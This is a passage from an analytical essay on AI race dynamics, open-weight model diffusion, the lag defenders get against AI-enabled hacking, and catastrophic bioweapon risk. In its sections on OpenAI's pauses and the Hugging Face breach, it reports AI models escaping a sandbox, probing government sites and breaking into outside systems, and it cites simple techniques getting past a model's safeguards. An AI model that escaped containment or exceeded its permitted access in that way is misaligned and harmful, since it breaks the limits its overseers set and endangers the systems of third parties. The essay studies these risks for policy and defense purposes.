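Diffusion among developers raises n, the number of teams. It also effectively lowers µ, because capability affects who wins only through the differences between teams, and diffusion shrinks those differences. Developers can read one another's benchmark scores, so the case in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities is probably the closest to reality. In that case, two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 face a 42% chance of disaster. With five teams and µ halved to 1, the chance rises to 83%.

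But not every project counts as a contender. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all intellectual work) in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If everyone knows that a team is far behind, adding it to the race model changes nothing, because the leader responds only to the runner-up. A hospital that uses an open-weight model to protect its network doesn't affect the race either. Diffusion therefore intensifies the race when it reaches developers near the frontier, but need not when it reaches only users. Open-weight models make it hard to reach users without also reaching developers, since anyone who can download a model to defend themselves can also build on it.

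The same result can be expressed in months. If full precautions would delay the leader by six months and its nearest rival is three months behind, the leader takes half the precautions at e = 1 and all of them at e = 0.5. In general, a leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least e times the delay they cause. Kokotajlo wants a three-month gap between competitors and expects alignment to cause a longer delay than that. If he is right, no leader in such a field would accept the full delay at maximum enmity. Halving the delay would help as much as doubling the lead, so easy alignment can compensate for a close race.

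A slow takeoff gives rivals more time to push down one another's safety standards. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others, until all reach equilibrium. A takeoff of a few weeks might end before precautions fell far.

But a long race also gives companies time to make deals and to retaliate against whoever breaks them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that could agree to pace themselves. What a firm develops internally becomes visible to its rivals, and starts to produce profit and risk, only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In this model, knowledge about rivals makes everyone safer because the contest is repeated, so firms that see a rival speed up can retaliate. The earlier result was the reverse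 because it described a single contest, in which seeing a rival close behind is a reason to cut safety. Companies that keep their best models unreleased for months, as some do, face the pressure of a long race and also make agreements harder to sustain.

Racing can also make takeoff faster than defenders were counting on, as companies move staff and computing power from safety to capability. METR found faster progress at Anthropic but didn't establish how much of the speed-up is due to competition. Whatever the cause, faster progress makes alignment harder. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI*, if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half the time to study each generation of AI, or to use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it.

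They add that much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous. A bad test result helps only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may feel that it can't. So race pressure makes alignment harder in practice, even if the technical problem is no harder than before.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to who was ahead. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This resembles the result that when teams know only their own capability, the weakest are the most reckless. Companies might be more careful than the participants because they have safety staff and regulators, or less careful because billions of dollars are at stake.

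Racing may also slow diffusion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy would also keep know-how from defenders as well as competitors.

### If losing costs less

The model's most important assumption is that the winner takes all. A decentralized strategy aims to make that assumption false. In the model, this means lower enmity, because a rival's success is less threatening to those who can defend themselves.

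In the example above, diffusion raised the chance of disaster from 42% to 83%. Under the formulas, with five teams and µ = 1, enmity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.22 to bring that chance back to 42%. Developers who had minded a rival's victory as much as a disaster would have to mind it less than a quarter as much as a disaster.

Developers might race less if they expected defenses to work, but defenses that succeed later won't reduce racing today unless developers expect that success. A developer may also believe that its competitors are reckless or malicious. Buterin's complaint that everybody in the race thinks they are the good guys fairly describes high enmity.

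The model stops when the first AI is built, but in a decentralized world the tenth developer's system could also cause a disaster, even if enmity were low. Whether rivals' AIs would be trustworthy depends on alignment as well as the pressure to hurry.

Markets might reward caution directly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market benefit each round in proportion to their speed, with a further prize for finishing. If outsiders discover that a team has ignored safety, nobody adopts its product and it gets nothing that round. An unsafe team that moves twice as fast as a safe rival gets two-thirds of the market if nobody finds out, compared with half if it had also been safe. Leaving aside the final prize and the cost of precautions, ignoring safety gives the team a smaller expected share once the chance of discovery exceeds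 one in four. Having many suppliers helps, because customers who learn that one company is careless can switch to another.

Sharing the prize also reduces what a developer gains by winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model and considers a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits. Such a clause could lower enmity among companies that mostly want money, but it would do less for a government that fears conquest.

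### Does racing pay?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the idea that racing is in anyone's interest. They are mainly concerned with countries, especially the United States and China. They begin with the case for racing as its supporters see it, then change the payoffs in three steps:

| Assumptions so far | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
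| Racing adds catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced.

The first change reflects the risks that racing makes worse. The paper lists five: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Technical alignment by itself removes only the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper also warns that AI could help a country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, which would make every nuclear power quicker to fire.

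The second change reflects doubts about a decisive strategic advantage. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and large leads are hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage a data center. Most of these doubts depend on diffusion, which makes it easier for rivals to catch up and so reduces what a developer gains by winning the race.

The third change adds what countries could gain by cooperating, for example through joint safety research and agreements that each can verify. The result is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back as long as the other does too.

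The argument depends mostly on this last step. With the third row's payoffs, racing is still never worse than holding back. If the other side holds back, both choices give 3, and if it races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. A cautious government would therefore race unless it believed that cooperation offered more than a solo victory. That belief is plausible if the risks are as large as the authors think, but a government that doubts the risks has little reason to hold it.

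Even in the last row, a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do then. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. If their final numbers are taken literally, a country does better by holding back when the chance that its rival will do the same is above one-third. They warn readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, so this threshold is just an illustration.

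It helps illustrate the effect of diffusion, however, because the paper's matrices have only two players. Suppose there are more rivals, each decides independently, and one racer is enough to spoil cooperation. To reach the same one-third chance that everyone holds back, each rival must hold back with a probability of 80% if there are five rivals and 90% if there are ten. So diffusion reduces the prize for racing but makes it harder to trust that nobody will race. Which effect is larger depends on whether outsiders can check what developers are doing.

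In 2025 the authors did not think a race to artificial general intelligence had begun. Governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. By contrast, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes a statement in the US government's plan that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". But people can also use race rhetoric to win funding or resist regulation, so developers' actions are better evidence.

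### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused training of its most advanced models again from September 20 to October 1, after agents probed government sites (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). During the second pause, it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorized behavior.

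These decisions count against the crudest version of the race argument, in which competition forces every developer to abandon all precautions. A leading company paused twice while strong rivals kept working. But the second pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models. A company could pause that long and still be racing, especially if another escape might set it back further.

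Both pauses also came after something had gone wrong. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Race pressure could explain this, but so could simple overconfidence, and we can't tell which from this episode.

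OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of its models had left OpenAI short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company gives up less by pausing a training run when it could use the same chips to serve paying customers. But OpenAI was still competing. On September 29, with training paused, it announced a large set of new products, and Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

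Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff earlier that month that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. By the end of September, he and other industry leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. This looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, since the leaders appear to want restraint if their rivals show it too. But they give up little by making public calls, and a pause that several companies started together, and that each could verify, would be much stronger evidence.

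The end of the September pause shows why verifying a pause matters. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, but Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it on October 24, after the company announced that it had tightened security and barred internet access during training. If rivals also learned of it then, a company that paused only because OpenAI did would have lost three weeks of training.

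### The White House accord

On September 29, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only a start.

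The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Such access is similar to what went wrong at OpenAI.

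An arrangement like this could ease a race by setting a shared minimum, which would stop companies from undercutting one another on safety, and by bringing in auditors, who would make customers more likely to find out which companies are careless. The accord doesn't yet do either. The companies have promised internal standards, so there could be six different standards, and an auditor's findings won't affect sales if they stay private. None of the deadlines had passed by early December. The companies have made the same promises at the same time, but they haven't shown that any of them will accept a delay that its rivals avoid.

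The accord also covers none of the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models. These companies are trying to catch up, and the experiment's participants were most inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind.

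## Do defenders get enough time before attackers have the same AI?

Defenders get a grace period each time a leading developer's AI gains a new hacking ability, and it ends when an open-weight model catches up. Until then, the ability is mostly limited to the developer, its customers and its chosen partners, who can use it to find and repair weaknesses. Afterward, criminals can download it too. In 2026, a few well-staffed software makers finished most of their repairs in time. Many other organizations fell behind even when someone had already found the flaws, usually because they couldn't check the flaws, fix them or install the fixes fast enough.

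### A model of exposure

Let L be the number of months between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing in a model that anyone can run. Let D be the number of months a defender needs to find the weaknesses the capability can exploit, fix them and install the fixes. The defender is exposed for D − L months if D is greater than L, and is not exposed otherwise.

| Months the defender needs (D) | Exposure if L = 10 | Exposure if L = 7 | Exposure if L = 4 |
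|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 24 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

For hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. At any of these lags, a system that takes 4 months to fix is fixed by the time attackers have the same AI. One that takes 12 months is exposed for 5 to 8 months at the 2026 lags, compared with 2 months at the longest 2025 lag.

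The formula holds only if defenders can start work on the day a capability appears. If a defender waits W months for access, its exposure is W + D − L. A partner with early access has W = 0. A volunteer programmer who waits for the open-weight model has W = L, so the exposure is D, whatever the lag.

Suppose the partner and the volunteer both need five months for repairs (D). If the lag (L) is six months, the partner finishes a month before attackers get the AI, and the volunteer is exposed for five months. If the lag falls to three months, the partner is exposed for two months, and the volunteer's five months of exposure start three months sooner. Faster diffusion therefore hurts defenders with a head start most. It helps other defenders if cheap tools that they can run and modify themselves reduce D. Defenders with early access gain overall only if D falls by more than L.

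The speed of takeoff determines how many of these races a defender has to run at once. If two new attack abilities appear each month and a defender is exposed to each for three months, it faces six at any time, compared with three if only one appears each month. A slower takeoff also stops work from piling up. A team that needs four months to deal with each new generation of AI can keep up if generations arrive every six months, but it falls another month behind with each generation if they arrive every three months.

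### Why attackers usually come second

The lag exists because the biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance as depending on how much its developer spends on computing power for training. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, each dollar buys more performance. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

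Falling costs have an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each developer reach a higher level on the same budget. In the paper's example, nobody can at first build a model with some dangerous capability. As efficiency improves, the largest spender becomes able to build one, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then, the largest spender can build even more capable models. For any particular attacker, L is the time between when the largest spender can first build a model with the dangerous capability and when the attacker can.

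The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how long that would be if followers simply waited for costs to fall. In image recognition, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months, and AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Together these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. A follower with a quarter of the leader's budget would be 13 months behind, and one with a tenth would be 22 months behind.

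The lags measured in hacking are much shorter. Costs may fall faster for language models than they did for image classifiers, and followers also have shortcuts. Pilz and colleagues list several, including leaked methods, theft, and published model parameters.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use the window to build defenses, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Leaders would keep some advantage even if models stopped improving, because they could run more copies. But the window is useful only if the leader notices the dangerous capability, and some capabilities may become apparent only after release. If someone steals the model on its first day, L falls to zero. They also warn that some fields, especially biotechnology, may favor attackers so heavily that a better model doesn't help the defender much.

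### How far behind open models are at hacking

AISI measured the lag with 70 narrow tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The tasks ranged from 18 that a technically minded novice could manage to 8 that would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

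AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete intrusion takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than an older Anthropic model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. AISI treats this exercise as weaker evidence than the tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no staff or software defending them, so the results don't show how a model would do against an alert security team.

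The open models were cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI notes that real costs may vary. It also didn't try to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models.

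In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its study's results whether open models would match those jumps.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close within about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, write that, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete, working attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open rivals such as Z.ai, but other testers also rate the model highly.

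Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability is for GLM-5.3 and combines several tests. The lag on a single test can be very different. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, and beat two leading closed models, so there was no lag on that test. Open models tend to look better on public tests, so Epoch's figure is probably the better guide to general ability, but a defender can't count on having six months against every kind of attack.

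### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, needed only weeks to fix hundreds of security bugs. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A single release fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity. Some of the bugs fixed that spring were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla shipped these fixes about four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

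Mozilla could move that fast because it already had a system for sorting and checking AI-generated reports and fixing the problems they described. It had built the system around an earlier public model and could switch to the better one as soon as it had access. Over 100 people contributed code. Some years earlier, Mozilla had also changed Firefox to rule out one whole class of attacks, and according to its logs, the AI repeatedly tried such attacks and failed. Defenses like this are especially valuable because developers can put them in place before anyone knows what the next model will find.

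Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.) Winning decisively would require AI to find nearly all of a program's serious flaws, and Firefox hasn't reached that point. A newer OpenAI model found 81 more in November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is fewer than the 271 found earlier, but the two searches differed too much to tell whether Firefox is running out of flaws. At the least, defenders have to search again whenever a better model appears.

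Other large companies also sped up. Anthropic reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both had early access to Mythos Preview.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company first asked closed frontier models to analyze the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that their safety guardrails blocked the work. Such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and keys from leaving the company. The guardrails had lengthened W for a legitimate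 defender, and the open-weight model cut it back to zero.

AI had also helped to detect the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security warnings with flagging it, and AI agents with reconstructing it from more than 17,000 recorded events. But according to the timeline in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models broke in on July 11 and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. By then they had reached the production database they were looking for. An intruder trying to cause damage could have done a lot in those two days.

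Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right, since a defense that works at Hugging Face can spread to other companies with similar staff, while a hospital may still need months to adopt it.

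### Where the work piles up

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. As part of the effort, the company also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports flaws to the people who maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. These are the figures for November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
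| Possible flaws that the AI found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, gives a harsher assessment based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total, while the ledger gained just 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger shows another 4,866 flaws that maintainers have heard about but that aren't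 marked as fixed.

The ledger probably understates the number of flaws patched. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had found a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's running total was 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. The running total rose by 208 during the two months in which the ledger gained 15. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, so Garrity's figures are a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole.

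Even on Anthropic's count, though, the backlog of open reports is growing. Figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the same page in May show 1,596 reports and 97 patches. From then until November, Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month, and maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if no more arrived. Some of those reports are mistaken or trivial, so there is less work than this suggests, but someone still has to read the reports to find out which ones matter.

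The head start also ended long before defenders had finished their work. GLM-5.3 became available at the end of August, and about a week later Anthropic's totals were 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches.

People are the main bottleneck. Anthropic wrote in October, in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It now offers a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves much of the checking to people who are often unpaid.

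Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and 6 were minor. The AI also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Where Garrity could compare ratings in September, the AI had rated 91.5% of flaws critical or highly severe, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Each false alarm takes time from real repairs, so AI that finds flaws faster can make D longer for a small team.

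Another weak point is the assumption that an attacker's AI will find the same flaws that the defender has fixed. The ledger lists 1,654 findings as duplicates, and Garrity warns that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find it first. That suggests considerable overlap, which makes it dangerous to delay repairs. But the 81 additional flaws in Firefox show that a new model can find what an earlier one missed. A defender who fixes everything on the list is safer, but may still be vulnerable to an attacker with a different model.

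### How a fix can help attackers

Publishing a fix starts a new race between attackers and users who haven't yet installed it. The changed lines of the program show attackers where the weakness was, so they no longer have to search for it, and the risk to those users goes up. The model so far has left this out because it assumes that a published fix ends the danger.

Suppose attackers need A days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and users take I days to install the fix. Users are then exposed for I − A days. Once open-weight models can turn fixes into attacks, their lag behind frontier models no longer helps defenders.

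*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) measured A for Firefox, whose fixes appear in public code before the finished update reaches users. Using only what was public at the time, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacks would have let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user just opened a malicious page. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest successful attack took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

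Epoch's researchers had spent over $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment, so an amateur could not have repeated the work from scratch for $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, and an update fixed it on October 27. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing, although a stronger model might succeed. No provider's safeguards stopped any of the work.

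Keeping code secret offers limited protection. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose code is not public.

Browser makers have responded by shortening the time between updates. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, and both Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. If a fix becomes public just after one weekly update, users wait seven days for the next. If attackers need two days to develop an exploit from the fix, users are exposed for the other five. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

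Most organizations take far longer than a week. A Moody's study described by Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, put the median time to install a patch at 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for other flaws. These figures are from February 2026 and may have changed. Attackers are much quicker. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) tracked 332 exploited flaws and found that the first attack came within a day of publication for 36% of them and within 30 days for 85%. CrowdSec sells security services, and its data show the first attack on any of 500,000 servers, so a typical server has longer. A delay of 87 days fits within a four-month lag, but it is far too long against an attacker who needs two days.

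The Moody's figures also show how hard it is to offset a fall in the lag L by installing patches faster. AISI's ranges imply that L fell by two to three months. To offset a two-month fall, the median organization would have had to cut its installation delay from almost three months to less than one. Even installing every patch immediately would not quite have offset a three-month fall.

### The PHP emergency

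In October 2026, defenders had to find bugs, fix them and install the patches all at once, under pressure. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, researchers had noticed several bugs in 2024 in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, showed that attackers could use such bugs to take over servers. The team reported its findings to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the foundation released patches for two critical flaws on October 21.

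Attackers were trying to exploit PHP2Shell before patches were available. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17 and says mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had been installed.

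By the end of the month, Whittaker wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. An organization's D can therefore change. Under enough pressure, and with a patch ready, many operators patched in days instead of the usual months. But they can't treat every flaw as an emergency, and many servers run versions of PHP so old that the patches may not cover them.

The episode also shows that a new AI capability can make old decisions dangerous. Leaving the bugs alone in 2024 was reasonable, given what attackers could do then. Other software presumably contains flaws that someone once judged harmless, and each stronger model may make some of them serious.

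### The small share that attackers use

Attackers exploit very few recorded vulnerabilities, so defenders only need to fix the riskiest ones quickly. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset. They recommend that defenders rank vulnerabilities by how likely an attack is, how exposed the system is, and how far the damage could spread.

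But VulnCheck counts 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by early November, so even if attackers used only 1% of them, that would be more than 900. If AI keeps raising the total and the share holds steady, attackers will use more flaws. Counting practices also affect the total, though. Mozilla, for example, used to group many internally discovered bugs under one public record and now gives each its own, which raises the total without giving attackers anything new. The PHP bugs, meanwhile, show the limits of ranking, because experts had once put them among the flaws that could wait.

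VulnCheck has identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic found, and knows of attacks on only two of them (0.45%). Early discovery may have let maintainers fix the flaws before attackers noticed them, or the flaws may never have been much use to attackers. Garrity leans toward the second explanation.

Moody's found no publicly documented criminal or state campaign on the scale of what OpenAI's models did in testing. It attributes this partly to the cost of computing and restricted access to the best models, and expects both barriers to be temporary. Most of the 2026 record also predates GLM-5.3, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if many attackers had such a model for a year.

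### Who keeps up

The balance between attack and defense varies across these cases. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine common arguments that hackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others. For instance, defenders can design their own networks and watch everything that happens on them, while attackers can choose when to strike and need to succeed only once. Which side has the overall advantage depends heavily on who is defending.

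Major browser makers and other large software companies are mostly keeping pace. They get early access to the best models, employ people who can check and fix what the models find, and can send updates straight to their users. Their remaining weakness is the few days between publishing a fix and delivering it. Online companies with good security teams are in a similar position, because they run their own software and don't have to wait for customers to install fixes. Hugging Face, for example, recovered quickly from an attack by a frontier model, though it couldn't keep the attacker out.

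Volunteer maintainers of open-source software are falling behind on checking and fixing reported bugs. Commercial products and public services depend on their code, so the backlog affects everyone else too. Free scans make the backlog worse unless someone also provides people, or sufficiently reliable AI, to check the results.

Hospitals, utilities and small firms fall behind mainly when installing updates. Lohn notes that smaller organizations can't afford large security teams or the best specialists, and that critical infrastructure is so varied and spread out that it is hard to defend all of it well. Defenders also need their systems to keep working, so a hospital has to test an update before relying on it. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again. These organizations used to have some protection because they weren't worth an expert's time. With a simulated intrusion costing $1.19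 to run, Moody's expects small and mid-sized companies to become more attractive targets.

The defense condition concerns catastrophes, and the PHP and Hugging Face incidents fell far short of that. But the slowest defenders include those who run power, water and medical care, where a successful attack could do the most harm. If a utility takes 12 months to repair its systems and attackers get the same AI four months after defenders do, each new generation of AI leaves the utility exposed for eight months. If a new generation arrives every six months, the next exposure begins before the last one ends, so the utility is never fully protected.

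## Can one undefendable weapon, perhaps a biological one, defeat the strategy?

A decentralized strategy has to hold against every weapon that could cause a catastrophe, so defenders might secure computers, power grids and elections and still lose to an engineered virus. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and cryptographer, made this argument in response to Buterin's original d/acc essay, and 80,000 Hours put it to Buterin in their 2024 interview. Dai expected AI to speed up research in every direction at once, so even one direction that strongly favored attackers could be enough to destabilize the world or cause human extinction.

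The strategy can be no safer than its defenses in the weakest domain. If defenses have a 95% chance of holding against hackers and a 50% chance of holding against engineered diseases, the chance that both hold is at most 50%, however much cybersecurity improves.

A weapon that is nearly impossible to stop doesn't necessarily defeat the strategy. Nobody has a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack, yet the world has survived nuclear weapons for eight decades, partly because few states can build them and those states fear retaliation. A weapon that is just as hard to stop is much more dangerous if small groups can afford it, because some of them won't care about retaliation. Biological weapons are the usual example.

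### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that each of n actors independently has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, the results are:

| Actors | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

To bring the risk from 1,000 actors back down to 1%, defenders would have to cut p to about 0.001%, which means stopping 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed.

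Risk grows over time, just as it grows with the number of actors. Ten actors who each pose a 0.1% risk per year also reach a combined risk of 63% after a century, so limiting the number of actors slows its growth but doesn't make a permanent risk safe.

Treating the actors as independent ignores what they have in common. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some weapon is feasible. If it is, each of 1,000 actors has a 1% chance of using it successfully, and if it isn't, none of them can. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if the actors were independent. If the weapon turns out to be feasible, though, a catastrophe is almost certain. Actors also influence one another. One successful attack could inspire imitators, which raises p for everyone, while a shared defense lowers it.

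Giving every actor the same p is also unrealistic. A thousand hospitals with powerful AI add almost nothing to the risk of a deliberate attack. Five groups that want to kill as many people as possible, each with a 1% chance of success, add 4.9%. The risk depends on how many dangerous actors gain the capability, and the publisher of an open-weight model can't choose who downloads it.

### When more investment helps the defender

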